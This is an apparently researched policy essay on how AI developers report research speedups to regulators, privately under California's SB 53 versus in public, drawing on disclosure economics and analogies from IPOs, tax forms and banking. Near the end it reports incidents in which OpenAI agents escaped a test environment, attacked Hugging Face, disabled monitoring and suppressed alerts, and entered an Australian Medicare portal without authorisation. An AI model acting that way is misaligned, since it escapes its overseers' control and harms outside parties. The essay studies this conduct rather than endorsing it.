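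In public, the same proof would leave the developer 2 worse off, because it would lose 4 with the rival and gain less than that with the regulator. Publicly proving a small speedup would also leave it 2 worse off, since it would lose 3 with the regulator and gain only 1 with the rival. If both audiences take public silence to mean that the speedup is large, a developer with a small one stays silent and benefits from their mistake. If they both take silence to mean that it is small, a developer with a large one does the same. Either way, the regulator can't be sure of learning the truth.

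Koessler finds that the sender always does better in public in such cases, but he is comparing this with private reports from which both audiences learn the truth. A developer that reports privately to a regulator sends its rival nothing, so it may well prefer the private channel.

A private channel can also stop protecting developers if they can prove how large their speedups are. The developer that fears its rival gains 4 by publicly proving that its speedup is small. If developers in that position regularly published their proof, a rival could guess that those that published nothing had large speedups, even if no regulator leaked anything.

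### Saying part of it in public

A developer can tell some things to everyone and others only to the regulator. In *How to talk to multiple audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2011) study a sender that can do both. In their model the truth can be any number from 0 to 1, and each of two receivers responds by choosing a number. The sender wants both responses to equal the truth. In one of their examples, the first receiver also wants its own response to equal the truth, but the second wants its response to be 0.25 higher than the truth.

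A sender limited to private messages can credibly tell the first receiver the exact number but can't credibly tell the second anything. If it can only send public messages, it can credibly say only whether the number is above or below 0.75. Goltsman and Pavlov improve on both with a mixed arrangement. The sender publicly announces whether the number is above or below about 0.732, then privately tells the first receiver the exact number only if it is above.

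They measure the sender's loss by the average squared distance between the truth and each response, summed over the two receivers. The loss is 0.146 with private messages, 0.135 with public ones and 0.129 with the mixture. The public part helps because it stops the sender from telling the two receivers different things about whether the truth is above or below 0.732.

After a "low" announcement, the sender has to say nothing more, even to the receiver that shares its interests. If it always told this receiver everything, the public announcement would affect only the second receiver, which would have no reason to believe it.

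A developer could copy this arrangement by publishing whether its speedup was above or below, for example, 3, and giving the regulator the exact figure only when it was above. The example gives this only modest support, since the mixture reduces the loss by about 4 percent compared with public messages alone. It also assumes that the sender and the first receiver want exactly the same thing, which is optimistic for a developer and its regulator. The second receiver is not much like a competitor either, because a developer would hardly want its rival to respond more strongly because the developer's research had become faster.

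### A laboratory test

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (2010), Battaglini and Makarov tested Farrell and Gibbons's predictions on 48 Princeton students. In each round, a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then reported "Heads" or "Tails" and was free to lie. The receivers chose between two actions, and everyone earned points worth 4 cents each. The students first played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 rounds in groups of three, in which both receivers saw the same message. Roles and partners changed at random every round.

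The groups of three played five games, one for each combination of private and public honesty that the theory allows. In the table, a truth rate of 50 percent means messages carried no information, because a random message matches a coin toss half the time.

| Game | Truthful when alone with first / second receiver | Truthful in public | Predicted in public | First / second receiver acted on the public message |
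|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with both (full communication) | 97.2% / 95.8% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% / 96.9% |
| Subversion | 97.2% / 72.2% | 79.7% | 50% | 21.9% / 68.8% |
| One-sided discipline | 95.8% / 72.2% | 92.2% | 100% | 96.9% / 17.2% |
| Mutual discipline | 43.1% / 62.5% | 93.8% | 100% | 95.3% / 92.2% |
| Honest with neither (no communication) | 72.2% / 62.5% | 56.3% | 50% | 54.7% / 70.3% |

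The senders responded to a second audience much as the theory predicts. In the subversion game, truthful messages fell from 97 to 80 percent when a receiver with opposed interests could also see them. In the mutual discipline game, they rose from 43 or 63 percent with one receiver to 94 percent with both.

For the first receiver, a private channel would have raised the truth rate by about 17 percentage points in the subversion game and cut it by about 51 in the mutual discipline game. The gain in the subversion game was smaller than predicted because many senders told the truth in public even when they had an incentive to lie. That incentive was small, since deceiving both receivers earned a sender only 5 points, or 20 cents, more than telling them the truth. A company with billions of dollars at stake might lie more often.

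The receivers were less reliable than the senders. In the one-sided discipline game, the sender told the truth 92 percent of the time, but the second receiver acted on the message in only 17 percent of rounds. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these students looked only at their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other receiver, whose presence kept the sender honest. Officials could make the same mistake by dismissing a developer's public figure as marketing when the developer also had good reasons not to exaggerate. The students made fewer mistakes with practice.

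Other experiments support the theory less strongly. Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, also found that public communication disciplined senders, but much less than the theory predicts. Li and Peeters, in *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, had the sender play an established firm with a reason to understate demand to two potential competitors. Senders revealed more than the standard theory predicts, and receivers picked this up, but their decisions about entering the market were no more efficient.

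### Penalties, repeated reports and visible action

The basic cheap-talk model has no penalties for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a cost of lying that rises faster as the lie gets bigger. In the earlier example, the developer that fears a cap gains 1 by understating a large speedup in private, so an expected penalty of more than 1 would keep it honest. Suppose each unit is worth $10 million and the state catches one lie in ten. The penalty would then have to exceed $100 million, but the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

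Farrell and Gibbons also leave out cases in which a report has direct consequences, whatever the reader believes. Their example is the many American firms that kept an accounting method during the inflation of the 1970s that raised their reported profits and therefore their taxes. These firms may have wanted the stock market to see high profits. A law that capped research at any company reporting a speedup above 3 would give a developer at 3.6 a reason to report 2.9. Investors might discourage it from publishing such a low figure, but they wouldn't see a private report.

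Developers also report to the same officials repeatedly, and Farrell and Gibbons set reputation aside. Suppose the developer that fears a cap understates a large speedup and gains 1, but the regulator finds out and assumes the worst from then on. The developer then loses 3 in every later quarter in which its speedup really is small. That could deter it from lying, but only if it expects such quarters. A developer whose models keep improving may expect its speedup only to grow, so it would gain little from being believed when it reports a small one.

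Finally, the rival in the model can't see what the regulator does. If the regulator acts visibly on some reports of large speedups, the rival can learn about those speedups without a leak. Suppose a quarter of reports leak, the regulator acts visibly on a third of the reports of large speedups, and the rival otherwise assumes the speedup is small. The chance that the rival doesn't learn about a large speedup is then 3/4 × 2/3, or 1/2. That is the lowest chance at which the developer that fears its rival has no reason to lie, so any more leaks or visible action would give it one.

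## What happened in other industries that report to regulators in private?

Companies in other industries have given regulators confidential information for decades, and some changes to the rules have let economists compare what firms did before and after. In 2010 the US tax authority began asking companies to describe their doubtful tax claims in private. In 2012 Congress let smaller firms keep their plans to sell shares private until shortly before the sale. A 1989 law, by contrast, made regulators' orders against banks public. Studies of these changes measure what firms filed, recorded and claimed, so they give only indirect evidence of whether firms were honest.

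### Firms that could file in secret

A company must file a registration statement with the SEC before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Before 2012, competitors could read the statement from the day it was filed, so a firm that later withdrew its offering had shown them what it was doing and raised no money. *The JOBS Act and IPO volume* (Dambra, Field and Gustafson, 2015) cites earlier research showing that firms withdrew one in five registrations between 1985 and 2000.

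The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act changed this in April 2012 for firms with annual revenue below $1 billion. Such a firm can send the SEC a confidential draft of its filing. If it decides to go ahead, it must publish the filing at least 21 days before its road show, the round of meetings at which it pitches the shares to investors. It can also sound out large investors before it publishes anything. The regulator and some investors therefore hear about the plan first, and competitors may never hear about it if the firm drops the plan.

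Dambra and colleagues compared the two years before the Act with the two years after. Among firms small enough to use the new rules, filings that ended in an IPO rose from 135 to 200, or 48 percent. Among larger firms, which couldn't use them, such filings fell from 28 to 26. US IPOs rose 50 percent overall, compared with 14 percent in five other countries with large stock exchanges. After allowing for share prices and other market conditions, they credited the Act with about 21 additional IPOs a year, an increase of 25 percent over the level since 2001.

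The Act also excused these firms from some accounting and disclosure rules, so the increase could have come from lighter paperwork. Two findings favour secrecy as the explanation. About 90 percent of eligible firms filed confidentially and over two-thirds sounded out investors early, while the share using each paperwork exemption ranged from 13.5 to 53.2 percent. Firms that went public after the Act also spent an average of 46 percent of sales on research and development, compared with 17 percent for those that went public before it. Disclosure is more harmful to research-heavy firms because competitors can learn a lot from their filings.

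The study is harder to apply to AI because biotechnology and drug companies accounted for about 85 percent of the increase, at a time when investors were paying high prices for such companies. Dambra and colleagues estimate that favourable markets explain at least a third of the rise in that industry, but they acknowledge that they may not have fully accounted for the boom. They also call it puzzling that technology firms, which presumably have secrets to protect too, showed no similar response. AI developers could resemble either group, because they sell software but depend on research that a rival could copy.

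*The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public*, which covers 213 offerings by eligible firms over roughly the same two years, contradicts even the basic finding. It found no increase in the number of IPOs, and it found that eligible firms sold their shares at a larger discount to the price the market then set. This difference appeared only among bigger firms that had newly gained the right to disclose less, and it was smaller for firms that were definite about which exemptions they would use. Investors seem to have paid less for shares when information was missing or vague. An official who reads a vague internal-use summary can't respond by paying less, but could treat the vagueness as a reason to ask questions.

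If Dambra and colleagues are right, their result applies best to voluntary arrangements such as pre-deployment access, because IPOs are voluntary too. A developer with a lot to lose from rivals learning its research speedup should be more willing to tell CAISI about it if it trusts CAISI to keep it secret. The study also supports Charnock and colleagues' suggestion that developers inform regulators first and publish after a delay, since the JOBS Act mostly postpones disclosure.

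The study doesn't show that secrecy made the filings more truthful. Firms had good reason to write accurate drafts anyway, because investors, competitors and lawyers would read the published version before the sale. A developer that sends Cal OES a summary doesn't expect any of them to read it later.

### Why a duty to report can discourage looking

Firms chose whether to have an IPO, but SB 53 compels large frontier developers to report. A firm that must report its findings can comply by not testing, since it then has nothing to report. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) studied sellers that can test the quality of their products more easily than buyers can. They found that a seller will leave its product untested only if the law makes disclosure mandatory, a result they call paradoxical.

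The result depends on how buyers interpret a seller's silence. When testing is free and disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding a poor result, and unravelling leads sellers to test and publish. When disclosure is mandatory, a silent seller that obeys the law can't have tested. Buyers therefore assume its product is average, so a seller that expects a poor result can safely skip the test.

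Suppose again, as in the running example, that speedups of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally likely and that the regulator imposes a burden equal to the speedup it believes a developer has. This time, developers don't know their own speedups until they pay to measure them. Half can measure them cheaply, and the other half would find it too expensive.

If reporting is voluntary, developers report a measured speedup of 1 or 2 but withhold one of 3 or 4. The regulator can't tell developers that withhold a result from those that never measured. Among silent developers, two never measured for every one that measured 3 or 4. Speedups average 2.5 in the first group and 3.5 in the second, so the regulator assumes that a silent developer's speedup is (2.5 + 2.5 + 3.5) / 3, or about 2.83.

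A developer that measures can expect to bear (1 + 2 + 2.83 + 2.83) / 4, or about 2.17, compared with 2.83 if it doesn't measure. Measuring is therefore worth about 0.67 to the developer, so it will measure if the cost is lower than that.

Suppose the law requires every developer to report any speedup it has measured, and all obey. A developer that measures will bear 1, 2, 3 or 4, which averages 2.5. One that doesn't measure has nothing to report, so the regulator assumes the average and that developer also bears 2.5. Measuring gains a developer nothing, so none will do it if it costs anything. The regulator then learns no developer's speedup, whereas under the voluntary rule it would have learned the exact speedup of a quarter of them.

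In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reached a less extreme result for firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Let *h* be the harm a product causes, π(*h*) the firm's profit when buyers know the harm, and E the average over all possible levels of harm. When disclosure is mandatory, learning the harm is worth E(π(*h*)) − π(E(*h*)) to the firm. This is its expected profit if it learns the harm and must disclose it, minus its profit if buyers assume average harm.

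Some firms will test even though they must disclose the results, because a firm that knows how harmful its product is can set a better price. But more firms would test if they could keep quiet about bad results. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure reveals the bad news that firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to learn more and so announce more good news.

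AI developers also have their own reasons to measure how much AI speeds up their research. A company that spends heavily on running models for research will want to know whether the spending pays off. A reporting duty is therefore unlikely to stop it from measuring the speedup altogether, though it might discourage careful studies that the company doesn't need for its own planning.

Economists disagree about how serious this problem is. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers have too much incentive to investigate when disclosure is voluntary, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that this kind of result depends on the seller and buyer starting with the same information. If the seller knows more before it investigates, a duty to disclose no longer produces the best outcome. A developer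 surely has a better idea of its speedup than Cal OES does, even before measuring anything, so its situation is closer to this second case.

A government could avoid the problem by requiring firms to investigate as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this would work if regulators could control testing perfectly, but they point out that regulators usually manage to specify little of it. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Regulators would find a test of research speedup even harder to specify.

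SB 53 puts developers in an intermediate position, because they must summarise "any assessment" but largely choose which assessments to make. Under the theory, the developer in the running example would hesitate to promise a quarterly study of its speedup, because it would have to summarise each one for the state.

But this developer has easier ways to keep the number private than not learning it. It can do the study and leave the number out of the summary, or have its finance team do the study and call it a productivity analysis, which would arguably not be an assessment of catastrophic risk. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has the information it is supposed to disclose, but Cal OES would probably need a whistleblower to find out. The duty will therefore probably affect what developers call an assessment more than what they know.

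### A tax form that changed the accounts

Something similar seems to have happened with American taxes. Since 2007, accounting rules have required companies to show in their public accounts a reserve for tax claims that the authorities might reject. The public figure combines claims from every country and several years, so the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) couldn't tell from it which claims a company doubted.

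In 2010 the IRS introduced Schedule UTP (for "uncertain tax position"), a confidential form filed with a company's tax return. The company lists and briefly describes each federal claim for which it has recorded a reserve. It ranks the claims by size but doesn't give amounts. *The Effect of Increased Private Tax Disclosure on the Relevance of Reserves* (Manlove, 2025) reports that practitioners and investors reacted badly to an early draft, which would also have required the largest possible tax adjustment for each claim.

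Like SB 53, the form depends on a record that the company makes itself. A company that doesn't want to tell the IRS about a claim can stop making the claim or stop recording a reserve for it. But to drop the reserve, it has to convince its outside auditor that the claim doesn't need one. It must also list any claim that it expects to fight in court, even without a reserve, but such cases are rare.

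Towery (2017), in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting*, used confidential tax returns and public accounts to find out which of these the companies did. After the IRS introduced the form, companies reported lower reserves but did not claim fewer tax benefits. They had apparently changed their accounts so they would have less to tell the IRS.

An earlier summary of the research, *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures of Tax Uncertainty*, describes the study's design. The data ran from 2007 to 2011. Companies with at least $100 million in assets had to file the form from 2010, but smaller ones only from 2012, so Towery could compare companies that had to file with those that didn't yet, and the years before the requirement with the years after. Reserves fell further at companies under continual IRS audit, which had the most to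 fear from listing a claim because examiners were already committed to checking their returns.

Towery inferred the claims from companies' federal tax payments, which also depend on many other things, and had only two years of data after the change. Companies might have given up a few of their riskiest claims without a visible effect on what they paid. However, *Does Schedule UTP Have Uniform Long-Run Effects on Corporate Tax Planning?* extended the period to 2013 and also found that companies reported significantly smaller uncertain benefits, but the share of their income they paid in tax didn't change.

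According to SF Magazine's *Reactions to Schedule UTP*, about half of the companies that filed the form listed a single claim, and the others listed two on average. The article calls these low counts surprising because companies' tax reserves typically come to 1 or 2 percent of their total assets. Some of the gap has an innocent explanation, because the reserves also cover state and foreign taxes, which don't belong on the form.

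Manlove offers a more charitable explanation for the lower reserves, which is that the private reporting duty made companies' public accounts more accurate. Before the form existed, companies tended to set aside too much, and only 24 to 48 percent of a reserve went to settlements with tax authorities. After the form was introduced, that percentage rose by 21 to 28 percent of its average. Other research suggests that companies documented their claims better because they expected closer scrutiny, and better evidence for a claim would let them honestly set aside less for it.

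This is plausible, but the measure could also improve if companies were hiding claims. Suppose a company has two doubtful claims, each with a $10 million reserve. The IRS finds one and collects the full amount, and the company releases the other reserve when the time limit for an audit passes. Half of its reserves have gone to settlements. If the company had never recorded a reserve for the second claim, the share would have been 100 percent, even though its accounts would have been less honest. Accounting rules require companies to assume that the tax authority will find every claim, so an unused reserve isn't necessarily a mistake.

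Manlove also tested whether companies now set aside too little and found no sign that they do. But this test also compares reserves with settlements, so it would probably miss claims that the IRS never discovered. Towery's and Manlove's explanations may both be right, for different companies or for different claims at the same company.

The form also affected what companies said publicly. *IRS Attention* (Bozanic, Hoopes and colleagues, 2017) tracked how often computers at the IRS downloaded companies' annual reports from the SEC's website between 2004 and 2014. Downloads rose after companies began publishing their reserves and fell after they began describing their claims in private. The IRS seems to have looked less at public reports once it could get better information directly.

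Companies then wrote more about taxes in those reports and changed what they wrote. Bozanic and colleagues think this is because a company loses little by hinting publicly at a doubtful tax claim that the IRS already knows about. But the study counted downloads, which don't show whether examiners used the reports. The additional tax disclosure may also not be any more useful to investors.

An AI developer could respond in the same way if it had avoided public statements mainly because it feared the regulator. Once it had told Cal OES about a large speedup, publishing the figure would no longer alert the agency. But publication would still inform legislators, who can't see the summaries, and rivals. The companies in the tax case, by contrast, were mainly worried about the tax authority, which the private form had already informed.

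Towery's result is the more worrying one for SB 53. Companies kept making the same tax claims but changed the record that obliged them to report. A developer could also keep automating its research and measuring the results, but produce fewer documents that count as assessments. This would be easier for the developer than it was for the companies, because no outside auditor has to agree that an assessment was unnecessary.

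An AI developer might have less incentive to rearrange its records, however. Companies under continual audit changed their accounts the most, and Cal OES has no examiners to follow up a summary as the IRS follows up a tax claim. A developer that expects no follow-up gains little by rearranging its records, but it has just as little reason to write a thorough report.

### When orders against banks became public

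Secrecy can also change how the regulator behaves. Before 1989, American bank regulators generally kept their enforcement orders against banks confidential. That year, after a wave of failures among savings and loan associations, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act, which required regulators to publish the orders.

*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) found that bank regulators issued more orders and intervened sooner after they began publishing their orders. This response was stronger in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that regulators were thinking about how the public would see them. The research doesn't show whether publishing orders made banks' own reports to their supervisors more or less candid.

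Confidential orders are hard to study because researchers can't easily find them. According to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*, Kleymenova and Tomy found some orders from before the law through the public documents that ended them, and copied others from 1983 and 1984 by hand from the US National Archives. They compared these with published orders from 1989 to 1997. The sample from before the law is less complete because it omits orders that appear in neither source.

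Regulators would probably have issued more orders around 1989 anyway, because so many institutions were in trouble. *Observing Enforcement* examines the savings and loan crisis and changes in competition as alternative explanations. A national crisis alone wouldn't explain why results varied with newspaper readership across counties, but counties with many newspaper readers also differ from others in ways that could affect their banks.

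Once their orders were public, regulators wrote longer and more complex ones with more boilerplate, presumably because they expected outsiders to read them. This is some evidence that people write more plainly in private, though these writers were officials, not companies. Regulators also relied more on signals that the public could observe. If they did so because such signals were easier to defend, they may have made less use of their confidential information about banks.

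In California, a similar reluctance could leave an accurate report of research speedup unused. Suppose Cal OES learned from a summary that AI had made a developer's research 3.6 times faster, but newspapers had reported nothing unusual about the company. An official who wanted the state to respond would struggle to justify that publicly without revealing the figure. The official would find it easier to act on a serious incident at another company, even if the summary described the greater risk.

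But under complete secrecy, nobody outside Cal OES would notice if the agency let the summaries go unread. The bank regulators' experience suggests that Cal OES would act sooner if the public could see more of its work. The agency could publish how many summaries it had received and how many it had followed up with questions, without revealing anything a rival could use.

### A few developers and one new office

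AI reporting differs from these cases in ways that could change the results. The table compares SB 53 with the two arrangements in which firms report privately to a regulator.

| | Draft share filings | Schedule UTP | Summaries under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to a report | The firm wants to sell shares | The company records a reserve for a doubtful claim | The developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use |
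| Who else examines the facts | Auditors, and later investors | Auditors and IRS examiners | No outsider has to |
| Whether the public sees the report | Yes, if the sale goes ahead | No | No |
| What the firm gains by reporting | Money from investors | Compliance with the tax rules | Compliance with SB 53 |

Dambra and colleagues needed hundreds of IPOs to separate the effect of secrecy from that of a rising market, and their estimate is still uncertain. Only a few AI developers are large enough that they must send summaries to California, which is too few for a similar study. If one of them started to report more, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it trusted the agency's confidentiality, had new lawyers or had more to report.

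Because so few developers submit summaries, officials can read them all side by side. If three developers reported their research speedups and the fourth didn't, the omission would be obvious, whereas the IRS can easily overlook a claim missing from one form among many. Cal OES could ask for the missing figure even without an express power to demand it, and officials would learn something from a refusal.

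Companies also need time to adapt to new rules. American IPOs increased most in the second year after the JOBS Act, which Dambra and colleagues attribute to the time firms need to prepare an IPO. Developers may likewise take several quarters to learn what others send to Cal OES and how the agency reacts. The first summaries could be unusually thorough because developers don't know what the agency expects, or unusually thin because their lawyers are cautious. Early summaries are therefore a poor guide to what developers will report once reporting is routine.

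The tax and banking agencies were also established regulators with experienced staff and other sources of information. An IRS examiner who doubts a company's form can inspect its books. A new recipient of AI reports has to judge each summary largely by its contents, at least until it has several years of summaries to compare. An incomplete record is therefore more damaging in California than it was at the IRS.

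The European Commission looks more like the IRS because it can request information and impose fines. Judging by the companies under continual audit, developers might try harder in Europe to keep awkward findings out of their records. But they can't avoid the European report by choosing not to assess something, because releasing a model triggers the report.

California could copy this feature by asking about facts that developers record for their own purposes. A company has to track how much computing its internal models use so that it can pay for the computing and divide it among its teams. If the duty to report depended on that figure, a developer would have to disrupt its own business to have nothing to report. Cal OES couldn't work out the research speedup from the figure, but it would know to ask about the speedup when the figure rose sharply.

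## What have AI developers told governments, and what have they told everyone?

There are too few AI developers for a statistical study, but their visible conduct is a partial test of whether fear of rivals keeps them quiet. If it does, they would leave anything a competitor could use out of their public statements and tell officials much more. If they mainly fear regulators, they would tell officials no more than they tell everyone. If they mainly worry about their reputation, they would publish flattering facts and disclose embarrassing ones only in private, or not at all.

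### What they publish about AI doing research

Anthropic and OpenAI both make public claims about how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's index of research led by Claude rose from below 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that staff accepted into the company's shared codebase in May.

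OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built its "automated research intern", the goal Altman had set for that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. Companies also mention particular uses in passing. For example, Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

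The table lists what a rival would still need to know after reading each claim.

| Published claim | What a rival would still need |
|---|---|
| Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development | Which tasks these are, how staff set them up and check them, and how much computing they use |
| Claude writes over 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code | How much generated code staff reject, and how they review the rest |
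| OpenAI has an automated research intern | The tools and instructions around the model, and the cost of each task |
| OpenAI's researchers used Codex to debug a training run | What Codex watched for, and what it could change without asking |

None of these claims is enough to calculate how much AI speeds up research. Suppose AI writes 80 percent of a company's code, ten times faster than people did. If coding used to take 30 percent of research time, AI now does 24 percent of the research work, and the formula gives a research speedup of about 1.3 times. If coding used to take 90 percent, the speedup is about 2.8 times. Anthropic's index isn't enough to determine the speedup, because Claude also helps with work that it does not lead.

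Competitors learn from these claims that handing research to AI works, and a company that feared rivals above all would probably want to hide that. So fear of rivals doesn't stop the leading developers from revealing the trend, though it may explain why they leave out the details.

Companies may omit these details because most readers have no use for them. There is better evidence that competition leads companies to withhold information about computing power, because many used to publish how much they used for pre-training and then stopped. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish normalised figures as a compromise. They point out that Anthropic already tracks its "raw compute scaleup", a measure of growth that needn't reveal the absolute amount.

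The companies also publish some unflattering information. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI published this figure, which is useful to a regulator who wants to know where people are still the bottleneck.

### What outsiders know about the private filings

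Much less is public about the summaries that developers send to California. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so a developer on the default schedule should have sent about three by October. When Mondaq's guide for company lawyers, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, came out, Cal OES had not yet released its reporting system and listed only contact details on its website. Developers may therefore have had to improvise a way to send the earliest summaries.

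The secure portal was open by August, but Cal OES does not say on its reporting page how many summaries it has received or name any company that has sent one. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because a developer can choose to report less often by writing to the agency.

The annual reports due from 2027 may not help the public judge these summaries either, since they need to cover only incidents. Every developer could send the state summaries with little detail for years without the public being able to tell.

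Companies' public documents give some idea of what the summaries should contain. Under SB 53, a large developer's published framework must explain how it reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model extensively inside the company, so a reader can work out when an assessment should have taken place. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reserved 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before using it widely inside the company. If that test counted as an assessment of catastrophic risk, Anthropic had to send Cal OES a summary of it. The public can't check whether the agency received one or how long it was.

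A developer could answer this question itself by publishing its own summary, which SB 53 doesn't prohibit. Charnock and colleagues suggest roughly this approach, in which developers redact the sensitive parts of their confidential reports and reuse the rest in public ones. This would take little work for a company that feared only rivals, since it could remove just the computing figures and the workflows. A company that feared regulators or bad publicity would have more to remove.

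The summaries may also leave out how much computing developers use to automate AI development. The experts who advised Newsom in November 2026 recommended that developers disclose this figure, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The agency that wrote the recommendations had consulted Cal OES as well as the experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the summaries routinely contained the figure, the state would have less need for a new duty to disclose it. This is weak evidence, because confidentiality rules may have kept Cal OES from telling the agency or the experts what the summaries contained, and the recommendation may have been meant to make the figure public or compulsory.

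### OpenAI and the attorney general

The best-documented case of a developer answering a government's questions is outside the SB 53 channel. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

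California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. He says the messages described selected incidents only in general terms. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

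No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI disputes how they portray it. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer had identified.

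If Bonta's account is accurate, OpenAI told a regulator little more in private than it told the public. Fear of rivals alone doesn't easily explain this. A competitor might learn something from a detailed incident report, such as how OpenAI sets up its test environments, but if that were OpenAI's only worry, it could have offered the details on condition that the office keep them confidential. The obvious alternative explanation is that the office could sue OpenAI, and later did. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, *v*₁ was probably negative, because OpenAI would have been worse off if the attorney general had learned the full extent of the problem.

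But the attorney general's office wasn't much of a private channel either. OpenAI gave the office a count of more than 80 incidents, which then appeared in a public complaint that every rival can read. A company that expected this would hold back both commercial secrets and damaging facts, so the two motives are hard to separate here. OpenAI may have told Cal OES more, because Cal OES can't sue anyone and has to restrict access to the summaries it receives.

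OpenAI's public statements about the same problem were fairly candid. It called the attack a "warning shot" and presented it as evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody directed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI also published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. In October, as Bonta acknowledges in his complaint, it reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

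OpenAI had little to lose by disclosing the attack, because Hugging Face had found it first and the public would have heard about it anyway. But the report about disabled monitoring was embarrassing, and it concerned internal use, which outsiders can't observe. A company that cared above all about its reputation could have kept quiet about it for longer.

### The Medicare portal

In another case, an OpenAI agent gained access on 18 June 2026 to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was aware of the incident in August, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. The case fits Bonta's allegation that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

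Of the 84-day delay, between 44 and 74 days passed before OpenAI knew of the access, depending on when in August it found out. The other 10 to 40 days came afterward. A duty to report could have shortened only this later period, because the time before discovery depends on whether a company monitors its agents well enough to notice what they do.

A competitor would gain very little from learning that an agent had entered a health portal, so fear of rivals is a poor explanation for OpenAI's wait after August. The company may have worried about how the Australian government or the public would react. It may also have needed time to find out what the agent had done and decide whom to tell, since reporting too early risks getting the facts wrong. The dates alone don't show whether either reason explains the wait.

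OpenAI publicly announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, within the same month. By then the victim already knew, so silence would have achieved nothing. In the Medicare case, OpenAI apparently knew before the government did, and the government waited at least ten days to be told. Two incidents can't establish a habit, but they are what one would expect if OpenAI discloses faster when someone else is likely to disclose first.

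SB 53 would probably not have sped anything up. The law requires reports only to California authorities, and it covers few incidents of this kind because, according to CalMatters, it is limited to cases such as deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". Earlier drafts covered more incidents, but an amendment listed in the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

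Newsom's November recommendations would widen the reporting duty and cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Under the 15-day limit, OpenAI would have been late unless it discovered the access in the last week of August. Under a 48-hour limit, it would have been late no matter when in August it discovered the access.

The Medicare case concerns notice of an incident, not research speedup. An incident has a victim who may complain and a date from which to measure any delay, while a developer's speedup can double without anyone outside noticing. A company that takes weeks to tell a government about something that affected the government's own systems is unlikely to hurry to volunteer a figure that affects nobody yet. But reporting a speedup involves no admission of fault, so the company's lawyers may be less worried about it.

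### What companies want from the law

Companies also reveal something of their motives when they support or oppose disclosure rules. The clearest sign that they fear rivals comes from a California law, AB 2013. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to train their systems, including the data's sources and approximate size, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of it.

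xAI sued over the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. It argues that AB 2013 forces companies to disclose proprietary training datasets, according to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*. AB 2013 provides for publication and not for private reports, so competitors would be among the first readers. The objection is what the theory of proprietary costs predicts.

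A lawsuit doesn't reliably show a company's motive, though. A company that wants to defeat a disclosure law will argue about trade secrets whatever its real concern, because courts protect trade secrets but rarely protect companies from embarrassment. A summary of datasets might also alert copyright holders whose work a developer had used, a risk unrelated to rivals.

The trade groups' objection to confidential summaries under SB 53 fits the theory less well. If the groups had feared only that rivals would see the summaries, better security at Cal OES would have resolved their concern.

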